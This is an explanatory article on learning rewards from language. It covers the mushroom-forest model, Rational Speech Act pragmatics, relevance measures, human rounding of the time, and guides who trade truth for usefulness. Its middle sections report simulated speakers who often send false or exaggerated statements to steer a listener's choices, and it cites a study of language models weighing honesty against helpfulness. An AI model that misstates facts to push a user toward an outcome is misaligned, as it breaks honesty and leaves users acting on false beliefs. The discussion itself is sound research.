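# Which features people mention when they instruct an agent, and how far their words generalize

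## How words can teach an agent what someone wants

A guide and a tourist stand at a patch with three mushrooms: a red spotted one, a red striped one and a solid blue one. The guide, who knows which kinds taste good, says "Take the red spotted one," and the tourist does. The tourist then forages alone for the rest of the day in patches where other mushrooms grow, and has only that sentence, which the guide chose for the first patch, to help decide which ones to take.

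She can interpret that sentence in several ways. Red mushrooms may be good, or spotted ones may be. Or the patch may have been poor, and the red spotted mushroom was the least bad option in it. She will pick different mushrooms later depending on which interpretation she chooses. The guide didn't mention green mushrooms, but none grew in the patch, so the omission isn't evidence that green ones are bad.

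When people instruct an agent, they tend to mention the features that settle the choice in front of them, but an agent that will go on acting afterwards needs to know what they want across many choices. A feature is any property of an option, such as a mushroom's colour or a flight's price. This difficulty arises whether the agent is a person, a household robot or a program that books flights. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers have built formal models of how a helpful speaker picks words and how much a listener can work out from those words about what the speaker values.

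### The mushroom world

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, set the problem in a world of nine mushrooms. Each mushroom has one of three colours and one of three textures. Its reward, meaning its value to the person, is the sum of the weights of its colour and texture. Green has a weight of 2, red 0 and blue −2. Spots have a weight of 1, a solid cap 0 and stripes −1.

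| | Spotted (+1) | Solid (0) | Striped (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Green (+2)** | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| **Red (0)** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Blue (−2)** | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The rule that gives each option its value is the reward function. In symbols:

R(a, w) = w · φ(a)

Here *a* is an option, φ(*a*) is a list of zeros and ones showing which features the option has, and *w* is the list of weights. With the features in the order green, red, blue, spotted, solid, striped, *w* = (2, 0, −2, 1, 0, −1). A red spotted mushroom has φ(*a*) = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 0 + 1 = 1, as in the table.

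A reward that adds up in this way is linear. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes linear rewards as standard in research on learning rewards from behaviour. The six weights could not express a preference in which spots are a good sign on green mushrooms and a bad sign on red ones, because "red and spotted" would need its own weight. The advantage of a linear reward is that a tourist who learns that green is worth +2 learns something about three mushrooms at once.

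The game's numbers and features are arbitrary. An earlier version, in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021), used shapes instead of textures. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) makes a language model the tour guide in a similar forest, where red is the tasty colour and stripes are better than spots.

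A patch holds three different mushrooms, so there are 84 possible patches. (The options available in one choice are called an option set.) In the guide's patch the rewards were +1 for the red spotted mushroom, −1 for the red striped one and −2 for the solid blue one, and the advice was right. Suppose the next patch holds a green striped mushroom worth +1, a solid red one worth 0 and a blue spotted one worth −1. The tourist takes the solid red one if she has concluded that red is good, or the blue spotted one, the worst of the three, if she has concluded that spots are good. Either way, she misses the green one, which is the best.

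If the tourist follows the guide's words strictly, she takes a red spotted mushroom wherever one grows and picks at random everywhere else. Over all 84 patches, this earns her an average of 0.25 per patch, far less than the 1.75 she would earn by always picking the best mushroom. Picking at random throughout would earn her an average of 0.

### A series of separate choices

Sumers and colleagues treat the tourist's day as a contextual bandit. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player faces several machines with unknown payouts, pulls one arm per round, and has to divide the rounds between trying new arms and returning to the best one so far. A contextual bandit adds information that changes from round to round. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) defines a round as one in which the learner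 observes a context, makes a decision and observes a reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a website that chooses which advertisement to show, where the context is the page the visitor is reading and the reward is a click.

This setting differs from reinforcement learning in general because the learner's action has no effect on the next context. The tourist's pick at one patch does not change what grows at the next. In chess, a move does affect what comes next, so a player has to plan, sometimes giving up a piece now for a better position later. Once the tourist knows the weights, she only has to add two numbers for each mushroom and take the one with the largest sum. Sumers and colleagues chose this setting because it isolates learning a reward from planning how to get it. If a tourist who always takes the mushroom she believes is best passes over a better one in the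 same patch, she must have misjudged the weights.

Features matter here because they let an agent apply what it learns about one thing to others. Sumers and colleagues illustrate this in the 2021 paper with an animal that eats bananas. If the animal links the good taste to the colour yellow, it learns something about the next banana, whereas linking the taste to one particular banana teaches it only about something it has already eaten.

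Unlike the usual bandit player, the tourist does not learn by tasting. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a shorter first account of the mushroom model, describes a learner who cannot observe rewards and depends on a speaker who knows the true weights and can see the first patch but not the later ones. The speaker produces one utterance, which the learner then uses to make one or more choices. The horizon is the number of those choices, including the present one, and a speaker with a long horizon in mind has reason to choose different words from a speaker with a short one.

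Many real errands involve choices that depend on each other. A traveller's choice of flight limits the choice of hotel, and a sentence about the flight may express only part of a plan. Sumers and colleagues concede that sequential settings will also need models of planning.

### Why learn the reward and not just the next action

A learner can copy an expert's actions or infer the reward function behind them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts the two approaches with a robot that learns to cross a city from example routes. The robot could copy the expert's turns, or it could work out that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs and use that preference to choose its own route. Inferring preferences from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formulated the problem in 2000, called the reward function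 "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes with approval. Unlike a copied action, which is tied to the situation in which the learner saw it, a reward can in principle be applied to new situations.

Behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function. The Gradient gives the extreme case, in which every option is worth zero. Any behaviour would then be optimal, so the all-zero reward fits whatever the expert does. The guide's patch shows a milder and more usual case. Suppose the tourist knows only that each of the six weights is a whole number from −2 to +2, which leaves 15,625 possible reward functions. The red spotted mushroom is the single best in the patch under 3,585 of them, so the guide's choice rules out more than three quarters of the candidates. Among those that remain, green takes each of its five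 possible weights equally often, so watching the guide choose from that patch, even repeatedly, would teach the tourist nothing about green.

One remedy is to watch the expert in another setting. Villin and colleagues cite earlier results in which two sufficiently different settings were enough to resolve the ambiguity. In their own method, the learner chooses the settings in which the expert performs. It learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods.

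The guide can teach the tourist faster with language. An instruction, an utterance that names an option to take, gives her roughly what she would have learned by watching. But the guide could also give a description, an utterance that states the weight of a feature, such as "green is worth +2", even with no green mushroom in sight. Sumers and colleagues count this among the main advantages of language over other ways of teaching a reward, because a speaker can warn of a poisonous mushroom that the listener has never come across.

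### Speakers who reason about listeners

The tourist can learn more from the guide's sentence if she considers why the guide chose it. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of this kind of reasoning. He observed that conversation is usually cooperative and grouped what hearers can expect of speakers under four headings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), and they should be truthful (Quality), relevant (Relation) and clear (Manner). Hearers who expect this can infer things that the speaker hasn't said. Suppose a driver mentions that she is low on petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a station round the corner. She concludes that he believes it is open, because otherwise his reply would be irrelevant. He can cancel the inference by adding that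 he doesn't know whether it is open.

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework expresses such reasoning as probabilities. In *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) build it from three agents, each reasoning about the one before.

At the bottom is a literal listener, L₀, who uses only the conventional meaning of the words. On hearing an utterance *u*, she keeps every state of the world *w* in which *u* is true and discards the rest:

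L₀(w | u) ∝ Truth(u, w)

Truth(*u*, *w*) is 1 if utterance *u* is true in state *w* and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so all the states in which the utterance is true are equally probable.

Next comes a speaker, S₁, who knows the actual state and picks his words with that listener in mind. He scores every available utterance by a utility U and favours the high scores, without always taking the highest:

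S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β · U(u, w))

β sets how strictly he maximizes U. With β close to zero he speaks almost at random, and with a large β he nearly always picks the best utterance. In most RSA models, U measures informativeness as the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener would give to the true state, often minus a penalty for long or awkward utterances.

A pragmatic listener, L₁, then runs the speaker model backwards. For each possible state she works out how likely the speaker would have been to choose these words, and she combines the answer with her prior belief P(*w*) by Bayes' rule:

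L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w)

Sumers and colleagues illustrate the recursion with Alice's sentence "I ate some of the cookies." Bob takes her to mean that she did not eat all of them, although "some" is literally true even if she did. Suppose the jar held three cookies, Alice ate at least one, and she can say either "some" or "all". A literal listener who hears "some" gives a probability of 1/3 to each of one, two and three cookies, while one who hears "all" is certain of three. If Alice ate all three, "all" therefore makes the listener three times as confident in the truth as "some" does, and with β = 1 she says "some" only a quarter of the time. If she ate one or two, only "some" is true. So when Bob hears "some", his probability that she ate all three falls from 1/3 to 1/9. If he takes her for a more careful speaker, with β = 3, it falls below 2 per cent.

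The same calculation applies when a speaker picks out an object by one of its features. Scontras and colleagues describe a scene with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, in which the speaker may use only one word. On hearing "blue", the pragmatic listener gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which would have been unambiguous. The listener thus learns something from the feature the speaker didn't mention. The preference for the square is mild, and a listener with a strong enough prior reason to expect the circle would still choose the circle.

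All of this depends on the listener understanding how the speaker chooses words. If Bob is wrong about how Alice chooses hers, he will be wrong about the cookies. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), which applies the framework to language models, gives the example of someone reading a sentence aloud. That person has to say what is printed and need not believe it, so a model of them needs a different rule from a model of someone making an assertion. The speaker takes a risk too. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), which is about alerts in a time-critical task, points out that a speaker who leaves things unsaid relies on the listener to fill them in, and to keep doing so as the situation changes.

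The usual choice of utility also leaves out relevance. Scontras and colleagues show that their speaker's rule breaks down into three factors, for truth, informativeness and economy, which they match to Grice's Quality, Quantity and Manner. No factor corresponds to Relation. Sumers and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a friend about to step into a busy street. A speaker who cares only about reducing the friend's uncertainty has as much reason to mention a passing cloud as an oncoming car. They propose scoring an utterance by what the listener goes on to do. Sumers, Ho and colleagues later argued, in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, for a speaker who cares about both the listener's beliefs and the listener's actions.

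In the mushroom model, the state *w* is the list of weights, and U is the reward that the listener earns. This substitution changes which statements count as good. "Green is worth +2" is true, and it states the largest positive weight in the forest. But it would not have helped the tourist choose at the guide's patch, which had two red mushrooms and a blue one but no green ones.

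## When a feature matters to a decision

How much a feature matters to a decision depends on the available options as well as on the weights. In the mushroom model, it equals the extra reward the tourist can expect at this patch from hearing a statement rather than nothing.

### Relevance as extra reward

Suppose the tourist is a literal listener who knows nothing about mushrooms. As far as she knows, each weight could be any whole number from −2 to +2, so she expects 0 from every feature. When the guide says "spotted is +1", she sets that one weight to 1 and leaves the others alone. She now expects a reward of 1 from the red spotted mushroom and 0 from the red striped and solid blue ones. Write R_L(*a*, *u*) for the reward she expects from option *a* after hearing utterance *u*. She tends to take the option that looks best to her, with some room for error:

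π_L(a | u, A) ∝ exp(β_L · R_L(a, u))

Here *A* is the set of options, π_L is the probability that she takes a given option, and β_L sets how closely she follows her own expectations. With β_L = 3, the value Sumers and colleagues used in their 2021 simulations, she takes the red spotted mushroom with probability 0.91 and each of the others with probability 0.045.

The guide knows the true weights, so he can work out what she will actually earn on average:

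U(u | w, A) = Σₐ π_L(a | u, A) · R(a, w)

At his patch this is 0.91 × 1 + 0.045 × (−1) + 0.045 × (−2), or about 0.77. If he had said nothing, she would have picked at random and earned −0.67 on average. The difference, 1.44, is the decision relevance of "spotted is +1" at this patch. A guide who only wants to compare statements can skip the subtraction, because it changes every score by the same amount.

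The table gives this gain for several statements at two patches, the guide's and the one the tourist came to next. The tourist's patch has green striped, solid red and blue spotted mushrooms, with rewards of +1, 0 and −1 respectively.

| Statement | True? | Gain at the guide's patch | Gain at the next patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green is +2 | yes | 0 | +0.99 |
| Spotted is +1 | yes | +1.44 | −0.86 |
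| Blue is −2 | yes | +0.66 | +0.50 |
| Striped is −1 | yes | +0.15 | −0.46 |
| Red is 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Spotted is +2 | no | +1.65 | −0.99 |

A feature can have a large weight and still be irrelevant to a decision. "Green is +2" doesn't help the tourist in a patch with no green mushrooms. It also doesn't help her in a patch where all three mushrooms are green, because it raises her opinion of them equally. "Red is 0" doesn't help her in any patch, because she already expected red to be worth 0.

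A true statement can also do harm. At the second patch, "spotted is +1" sends the tourist to the blue mushroom. If she had already learned the weights of the three colours, hearing about spots would not change her choice, because the green mushroom would still look best. So whether a feature is decision-relevant depends on the listener and the patch, and a speaker may be right to mention spots at one patch but not at the next.

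This view of relevance is older than the mushroom game. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* credits it to Prashant Parikh (1992), Robert van Rooij (2003) and Anton Benz (2006), who held that an utterance is relevant if it improves the listener's subsequent decision. Statisticians had long valued information in a similar way, but from the point of view of the person deciding. Before she learns the answer, she estimates its value by averaging over the answers she thinks possible. Free information never has a negative value by this measure, because she can ignore it. The guide, by contrast, already knows the answer and can see when a particular truth would lead the listener to the wrong mushroom.

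He can also see when a falsehood would help. Spots are worth +1, so "spotted is +2" is an exaggeration, but at his patch it gains the tourist 1.65, while the truth gains her 1.44. The larger number makes her more confident in the right choice, raising her probability of taking the red spotted mushroom from 0.91 to above 0.99. The exaggeration helps because listeners don't always take the option that looks best to them. If she always did, it would gain her nothing extra here.

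The six true statements are equally informative. Each fixes one weight and leaves the other five open, which cuts the number of reward functions that the tourist considers possible from 15,625 to 3,125. A guide who wanted only to reduce the tourist's uncertainty would have no reason to talk about spots instead of green at the first patch, or about green instead of spots at the second.

### Relevance as a change of mind

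A rival account ignores actions and measures relevance by how a remark changes the listener's beliefs. Much of linguistics works with a "question under discussion", the question that speakers are currently trying to settle. On the standard theory, a remark is relevant if it rules out one of the possible answers. This is too strict for ordinary conversation. If someone asks whether the picnic is off and hears "if it rains", the reply is plainly relevant, even though it rules out neither yes nor no. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* (Warstadt, Agha and Franke, 2026) therefore treats relevance as a matter of degree and asks which measure of belief change best matches people's own sense of relevance.

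Warstadt and colleagues wrote twelve short dialogues, each built around a yes-or-no question. In one, the participant plays a burglar who asks an accomplice whether anyone is inside a house. The accomplice may reply that the whole family is in, that he heard voices, that there is a light on, or that the house has two entrances. Participants estimated the probability of a "yes" before and after reading the reply, said how committed they were to each estimate, and then rated how relevant the reply was. The researchers recruited 279 people and kept the data from the 220 who passed their checks.

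Of the nine measures compared, one based on the Bayes factor predicted the ratings best, beating the next best by 201 in log-likelihood, with a standard error of 21. The Bayes factor is the number by which a reply multiplies the odds of a "yes". The score is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller odds to the larger, comparing the odds before and after the reply, so it lies between 0 and 1. A reply that moves someone from 50 to 60 per cent changes the odds from 1 to 1.5 and scores 0.33. A reply that moves her from 90 to 99 per cent changes the odds from 9 to 99 and scores 0.91, although the probability rises by 9 percentage points instead of 10. People evidently rate a reply highly when it nearly settles the question.

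People judged some replies relevant even though their estimate had hardly changed, partly because a reply can change how confident they are in that estimate. For example, someone who has seen two red apples and one green one come out of a barrel may guess that two thirds of the apples are red. An inventory that confirms the guess doesn't change the estimate, but it removes the doubt. Warstadt and colleagues' predictions improved when they added a measure of such changes in confidence.

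This counts against the decision-theoretic account less than the title suggests, because the comparison included no decision-theoretic measure. Warstadt and colleagues excluded such measures, arguing that they require a list of possible actions with a payoff for each, whereas people can tell that "it already started to rain" bears on whether a wedding will be outdoors without knowing what the guest means to do about it. That objection is fair for their dialogues but not for the mushroom game, where the actions and payoffs are visible.

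Their results also leave open the possibility that relevance judgments depend on more than beliefs. When 151 new participants rated relevance without first estimating any probabilities, the correlation between the Bayes-factor measure and each item's average rating fell from 0.89 to 0.77. Estimating probabilities first seems to make people rely more on their beliefs when they judge relevance, though the two groups took part more than a year apart and may have differed in other ways. Warstadt and colleagues also cite an experiment by the psycholinguist Herbert Clark in which a caller's purpose affected the answers he got. The caller asked liquor stores whether a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than five dollars. Staff more often told him the price if he said he wanted to buy some bourbon, and more often said yes or no if he said he had five dollars to spend.

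Choosing the question to suit the decision brings the two accounts closer together. All six true statements about mushrooms are equally good answers to the question of what each colour and texture is worth. But "green is +2" doesn't answer the question of which mushroom in this patch is best if nothing green grows there. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, the documentation of a code library of linguistic models, notes that a question under discussion can be derived from a decision problem in this way. A pure measure of belief still ignores the stakes, because a statement scores the same whether it steers the tourist away from a mushroom that is nearly as good as the best one or away from a terrible one.

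### Three simulated speakers

Sumers and colleagues compared these aims in 2021 by simulating speakers who differ only in what they are trying to achieve. Their belief speaker wants the listener to give the true weights as high a probability as possible. Their action speaker picks out the best option *a*\* in advance and wants the listener to take it. Their combined speaker wants her to earn as much as she can, whichever option she takes. In symbols, the utilities are:

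- Belief speaker: log P_L(w | u)
- Action speaker: log π_L(a\* | u, A)
- Combined speaker: Σₐ π_L(a | u, A) · R(a, w)

If a friend is about to step into a busy street, the action speaker would tell her, "Cross after that car." The combined speaker might tell her, "Look both ways," which also covers cars he can't see and will help her at the next junction.

Such speakers were hard to tell apart in the older literature, which usually relied on a signalling game of the kind David Lewis described in 1969, where one option is right and all others are equally wrong. Sumers and colleagues built such a game as a special case, with one very valuable object and two worth nothing. The three speakers behaved identically in it, because informing the listener and directing her are equivalent when only one option has any value.

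They then assigned each option a value, using the weights from the mushroom forest with shapes in place of textures, so that circles were worth +1. Each speaker could send a literal listener one message, true or false, stating a value for one feature. They ran all three speakers through all 84 option sets and recorded the listener's average earnings in the current set. They also recorded her future reward, which is the average she would earn by using the same message in all 84 sets.

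| What the speaker considers | Speaker | True messages | Best option taken | Reward on the spot | Future reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three options present | Belief | 100% | 50% | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| The three options present | Action | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.486 |
| The three options present | Combined | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.522 |
| All nine options | Belief | 100% | 50% | – | 0.539 |
| All nine options | Action | 44% | 57% | – | 0.748 |
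| All nine options | Combined | 53% | 63% | – | 0.949 |

The belief speaker treats all true messages as equally good, so it picks one at random. If the listener applied each message to all 84 sets, "green is +2" would earn her 1.28 on average, "blue is −2" would earn 0.96, "circles are +1" would earn 0.56, and the message about the shape worth −1 would earn 0.43. The two messages about zero weights would earn her nothing. The mean of the six is 0.539. Because this speaker ignores which options are present, its message does as well on average in other sets as in the current one.

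In the simulation, the other two speakers more than double the listener's immediate reward. They talk about features that separate the options in front of her, and they overstate them. When she later faces other option sets, she does slightly worse than if she had heard a truth picked at random. Her future reward is 0.522 with the combined speaker and 0.539 with a random truth, a gap too small to show that relevance ruins generalization. Still, almost none of the large immediate advantage carries over to other option sets.

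The action and combined speakers differ when options other than the best one also matter. One set held a red circle, which was best, and a blue square with a large negative reward. The action speaker got the listener to the red circle 74 per cent of the time, and the combined speaker only 63 per cent. The listener still earned more with the combined speaker, 0.482 against 0.456, because that speaker's instructions did more to keep it away from the blue square. Neither speaker mentioned green, which was absent from the set.

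Sumers and colleagues then had the speakers treat all nine options as one large choice and tested the resulting messages on the 84 smaller ones. The combined speaker's future reward rose from 0.522 to 0.949. It now mostly mentioned the extreme weights, such as "green is +2" and "blue is −2", and more than half of its messages were true. The action speaker improved less. Its messages were aimed at getting the listener to take the green circle, the best of the nine options, and the false "circles are +2" served that aim as well as the true "green is +2". When a choice didn't include the green circle, its messages guided the listener poorly.

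Some of the falsehood in the table comes from random error, because the simulated speakers choose good messages more often than bad ones but not always. Without that error, a combined speaker who considers only the options present still tells the truth only 49 per cent of the time. The listener's immediate reward is then 1.67, close to the 1.75 she would get if she knew all the weights, and her future reward is 0.71. If the speaker considers all nine options instead, he always says "green is +2", which is true, and her future reward is 1.28. He still doesn't value truth for its own sake, but chooses this message because it serves her best across the wider range of options.

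### Telling the time

The simulated speakers give no weight to truth, though people presumably give it some. Even so, people easily give up a little accuracy. Someone whose watch reads 3:08 will usually tell a stranger that it is ten past three. *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time* (Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber, 2002) reports three experiments on this habit, all done by asking people in public places in France for the time.

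The experimenters did not look at anyone's watch, so they couldn't tell whether a particular person had rounded. But one minute in five is a multiple of five, so if nobody rounded, 20 per cent of answers would end in a multiple of five. Anything beyond that must come from rounding. The share of people who round is the percentage of such answers minus 20, divided by 80.

| Where and whom | Condition | Answers analysed | Share who round |
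|---|---|---|---|
| Male science students, Paris | Analogue watch | 49 | 97% |
| Male science students, Paris | Digital watch | 38 | 57% |
| Shoppers in Lille, analogue watches | Plain request | 44 | 94% |
| Shoppers in Lille, analogue watches | Asker is setting his watch | 42 | 49% |
| Walkers in the Luxembourg Gardens, analogue watches | Appointment 16 to 30 minutes away | 40 | 97% |
| Walkers in the Luxembourg Gardens, analogue watches | Appointment within 14 minutes | 59 | 75% |

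Laziness could explain the rounding on analogue watches, where the hand sits near a five-minute mark, but it can't explain why more than half of the students with digital watches rounded, since reading out the digits would have been easier. The experimenters in Lille also addressed the possibility that people round because they don't trust their watches. When the asker held up a wristwatch and said it was going wrong, about half the shoppers gave the time to the minute, so many people who round must be able to give a more precise time when it matters. The other half still rounded, and laziness or distrust may fully explain why.

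The result from the Luxembourg Gardens is the most telling, though also the weakest statistically (p = 0.01). There the asker mentioned only an appointment at a certain time and said nothing about accuracy. Two minutes may decide whether a person with three minutes left should hurry, but they make no difference to someone with twenty to spare. Some of those asked worked this out within a few seconds and adjusted their answers.

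Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber explain this with relevance theory, which Dan Sperber developed with Deirdre Wilson. The theory holds that an utterance is more relevant the more true conclusions the hearer can draw from it and the less effort it takes to process. "Ten past three" is easier to take in than "eight minutes past" and supports the same conclusions about an appointment at half past. The decision-theoretic account also treats the two answers as equally useful, since both lead to the same action, but it needs a separate term for effort to explain why people prefer the round number. The experiments do not decide between these explanations, but they show that strangers fit the precision of an answer to the use they think the asker will make of it. If the asker later set her watch by "ten past three", it would be two minutes fast, because the stranger had answered for a different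 purpose.

### How much truth people give up

Rounding is a mild falsehood, and it saves effort, which muddies the comparison between truth and usefulness. In their *Psychological Review* paper, published online in 2023, Sumers and colleagues separated the two with the mushroom game. Participants played the guide. They knew the weights, saw a patch of three mushrooms and advised a tourist who had no other source of information. The model that Sumers and colleagues fitted to their choices adds up two utilities:

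U(u | w, A) = λ · U_relevance + (1 − λ) · U_truth

U_relevance is the average reward the tourist earns after hearing the statement. U_truth is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The weight λ runs from 0, for a guide who cares only about truth, to 1, for a guide who cares only about the tourist's reward.

In the first experiment participants chose freely among 30 statements, which paired each of the six features with each value from −2 to +2. Six of the 30 were true. In the second they saw a single statement at a time and, as *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* describes the procedure, moved a slider between saying it and staying silent. Here the researchers picked statements that set truth against usefulness. "Red is +1" is false, but at the guide's patch it keeps the tourist away from the blue mushroom. "Spotted is +1" is true and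 leads her astray where the only spotted mushroom is blue. In both experiments some participants had instructions that favoured truth, some had instructions that favoured helping the tourist, and some had neutral ones. Linglib gives the fitted values of λ:

| Instructions | Free choice among 30 statements | Say it or stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring truth | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Neutral | 0.55 | 0.75 |
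| Favouring usefulness | 0.85 | 0.90 |

With neutral instructions, people in both experiments fell well between the extremes of never saying anything false and only maximizing the tourist's reward. In the second experiment, they became more willing to say something false the more it would help, which is consistent with a gradual trade-off. In the free-choice experiment, people also leaned towards saying what is good over saying what is bad, a smaller pattern that neither utility covers. To account for this, Linglib's version of the model adds a penalty for statements with negative values.

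A false statement scores 2 points lower on truth than a true one, so a guide prefers the falsehood only if it earns the tourist at least 2(1 − λ)/λ more reward. That threshold is 3.71 points at λ = 0.35, 1.64 at λ = 0.55 and 0.35 at λ = 0.85. Even 1.64 is a lot in a forest where the best mushroom is worth 3. At the guide's patch, "spotted is +2" earns the tourist only 0.21 more than "spotted is +1" if she follows her expectations closely (β_L = 3), so even the guide with λ = 0.85 would tell the truth. If she follows them less closely (β_L = 1), the exaggeration earns her 0.53 more, and the guide with λ = 0.85 would exaggerate, but the guide with λ = 0.55 still would not.

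The experiments rule out a guide who cares only about the tourist's reward from a literal reading of his words. They do not by themselves refute relevance theory, although Linglib treats them as a refutation on the reading that the theory predicts λ = 1. Relevance theory counts the true conclusions that a hearer draws and allows her to ignore the false ones. For example, someone who hears "I'll be ready in a second" doesn't take the speaker to mean exactly one second. The tourist in the model takes every number at face value, so an exaggeration gives her a false belief that a real hearer might never form.

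The neutral value of λ also rose from 0.55 to 0.75 between the two experiments, and the instructions had a larger effect. People do not seem to weigh truth against usefulness the same way in every task. The available choices may explain part of the difference. A guide with 30 statements to pick from can nearly always find one that is both true and helpful, but a guide with only one statement, which is useful but false, has to say it or leave the tourist to guess.

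### Using a stated weight at another patch

A tourist who hears "spotted is +2" and walks on has to decide how far to believe the number. If the exaggeration is all she knows, it does her no harm. Her future reward is 0.64, slightly more than the 0.56 she would get from the true "spotted is +1", because spots really are good in this forest and the larger number makes her choose spotted ones more consistently.

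The exaggerated number can cause errors when she adds it to other weights. Suppose she has also learned that green is +2, and she comes to a patch with a solid green mushroom and a red spotted one. With the true weight for spots, she would compare 2 with 1 and take the green one. With the exaggerated weight, both come to 2, so she picks at random between a mushroom worth 2 and one worth 1. Like a rounded time, a number fitted to one comparison is unreliable in another.

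A false statement can be far worse than an exaggeration. At the patch with the green striped, solid red and blue spotted mushrooms, the guide could say "green is +2" or "striped is +2". Both statements lead the tourist to the green striped mushroom and gain her 0.99, so she can't tell from that reward whether the statement was true. A guide who considers only the tourist's reward at that patch has no reason to prefer either statement. But stripes are really worth −1, and if the tourist keeps believing they are good, she will lose 0.64 per patch on average, whereas "green is +2" would have earned her 1.28.

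The experiments with people suggest that she has some protection here. Every fitted λ was below 1, which means the guides gave some weight to truth, and such a guide will choose a true statement over a false one that helps as much. She can therefore trust a stated weight more if the guide was free to say what he liked than if he had few statements to choose from.

That shows only whether the weight is true. The guide's best true statement for his own patch was "spotted is +1", and a tourist who uses it throughout the forest earns 0.56 per patch. "Green is +2" would have earned her more than twice as much, but a guide thinking only of the three mushrooms in front of them had no reason to say it.

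## How many choices the speaker has in mind

The guide would have had a reason to mention green if he had been thinking about the rest of the tourist's day. The 2022 model by Sumers and colleagues represents how far ahead he is thinking with a horizon, H, the number of choices she will make based on what he says. A guide who walks beside the tourist and speaks at every patch has a horizon of 1. If he speaks at one patch and she then visits three more alone, his horizon is 4.

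### This patch and the later ones

The guide can score an utterance by what it earns the tourist at the patch in front of him, as Sumers and colleagues' combined speaker does. This score, which the previous section called U, is the present utility, U_present.

He can't see the later patches, but he knows how often each possible patch turns up, written P(*A*). Averaging the same quantity over all of them gives the future utility, which is the tourist's future reward from that utterance:

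U_future(u | w) = Σ_A P(A) · U_present(u | w, A)

In the forest, all 84 patches are equally likely. What grows at one patch has no bearing on what grows at the next, so each of the H − 1 patches still to come is worth U_future on average. The whole day is worth U_present + (H − 1) · U_future, and dividing by H gives the average per choice:

U(u | w, A, H) = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

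With a horizon of 1, only the present patch counts. With a horizon of 2 it counts for half, and with a horizon of 10 for a tenth. (A related model of flight booking, by Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, has a "nearsightedness" weight in place of a count of choices.)

### Instructions and descriptions

The guide can give any of nine instructions, one for each mushroom, or any of the 30 descriptions that pair a feature with a value. Sumers and colleagues define both kinds of sentence by what a literal listener does on hearing them.

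A literal listener carries out an instruction if she can and otherwise picks at random:

- If the named option is in A, π_L(a | u, A) is 1 for that option and 0 for the rest.
- If it is not in A, π_L(a | u, A) is 1/|A| for every option, where |A| is the number of options.

A description changes her beliefs first and her choices second. She keeps only the lists of weights that fit the statement, and the reward she expects from an option is its average over those lists:

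R_L(a, u) = Σ_w L₀(w | u) · R(a, w)

She then chooses by expected reward, as before.

Sumers and colleagues call an instruction a partial policy because it specifies what to do in only some patches. "Take the spotted red one" applies in the 28 patches where that mushroom grows. There the literal listener obeys it even if a spotted green one, worth three times as much, grows alongside. The description "Spotted is +1" affects her choice in the 63 of 84 patches where some mushrooms have spots and others don't. However, an instruction can single out one mushroom by both colour and texture, while a description covers only one feature.

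### A worked example

Suppose the patch in front of the guide has a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). For simplicity, suppose also that the tourist always takes the mushroom with the highest expected reward, breaks ties at random, and expects 0 from any feature she knows nothing about.

"Take the spotted red one" earns her 1 here. Later, she finds a spotted red mushroom in a third of the patches and earns 1 there too. In the other two thirds, she picks at random among the remaining eight kinds, whose rewards average −1/8. Her future reward is therefore 1/3 − 1/12 = 0.25 per patch, as mentioned in the first section.

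"Spotted is +1" also earns her 1 here. Of the 84 patches, 64 contain at least one spotted mushroom, and the three spotted kinds are worth 1 on average. The other 20 patches yield −0.5 on average, so her future reward is 0.64. (The figure in the previous section was 0.56, because that tourist sometimes took a mushroom other than the one that looked best.)

If she hears "Blue is −2", she avoids the blue mushroom and picks at random between the two red ones, for an average of 0.5. In later patches she avoids blue except in the one patch where all three mushrooms are blue, and she averages 0.96.

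"Green is +2" doesn't help the listener in the current patch, so she picks at random and earns −0.67 on average. In 64 of the 84 later patches, she uses it to pick a green mushroom, worth 2 on average. She averages −1 in the other 20, so her average across all 84 is 1.29.

The table combines these figures for several horizons, with the best utterance for each in bold.

| Utterance | Present | Future | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 4 | H = 5 | H = 10 |
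|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the spotted red one | 1 | 0.25 | **1** | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Spotted is +1 | 1 | 0.64 | **1** | **0.82** | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Blue is −2 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.73 | **0.81** | **0.85** | 0.87 | 0.92 |
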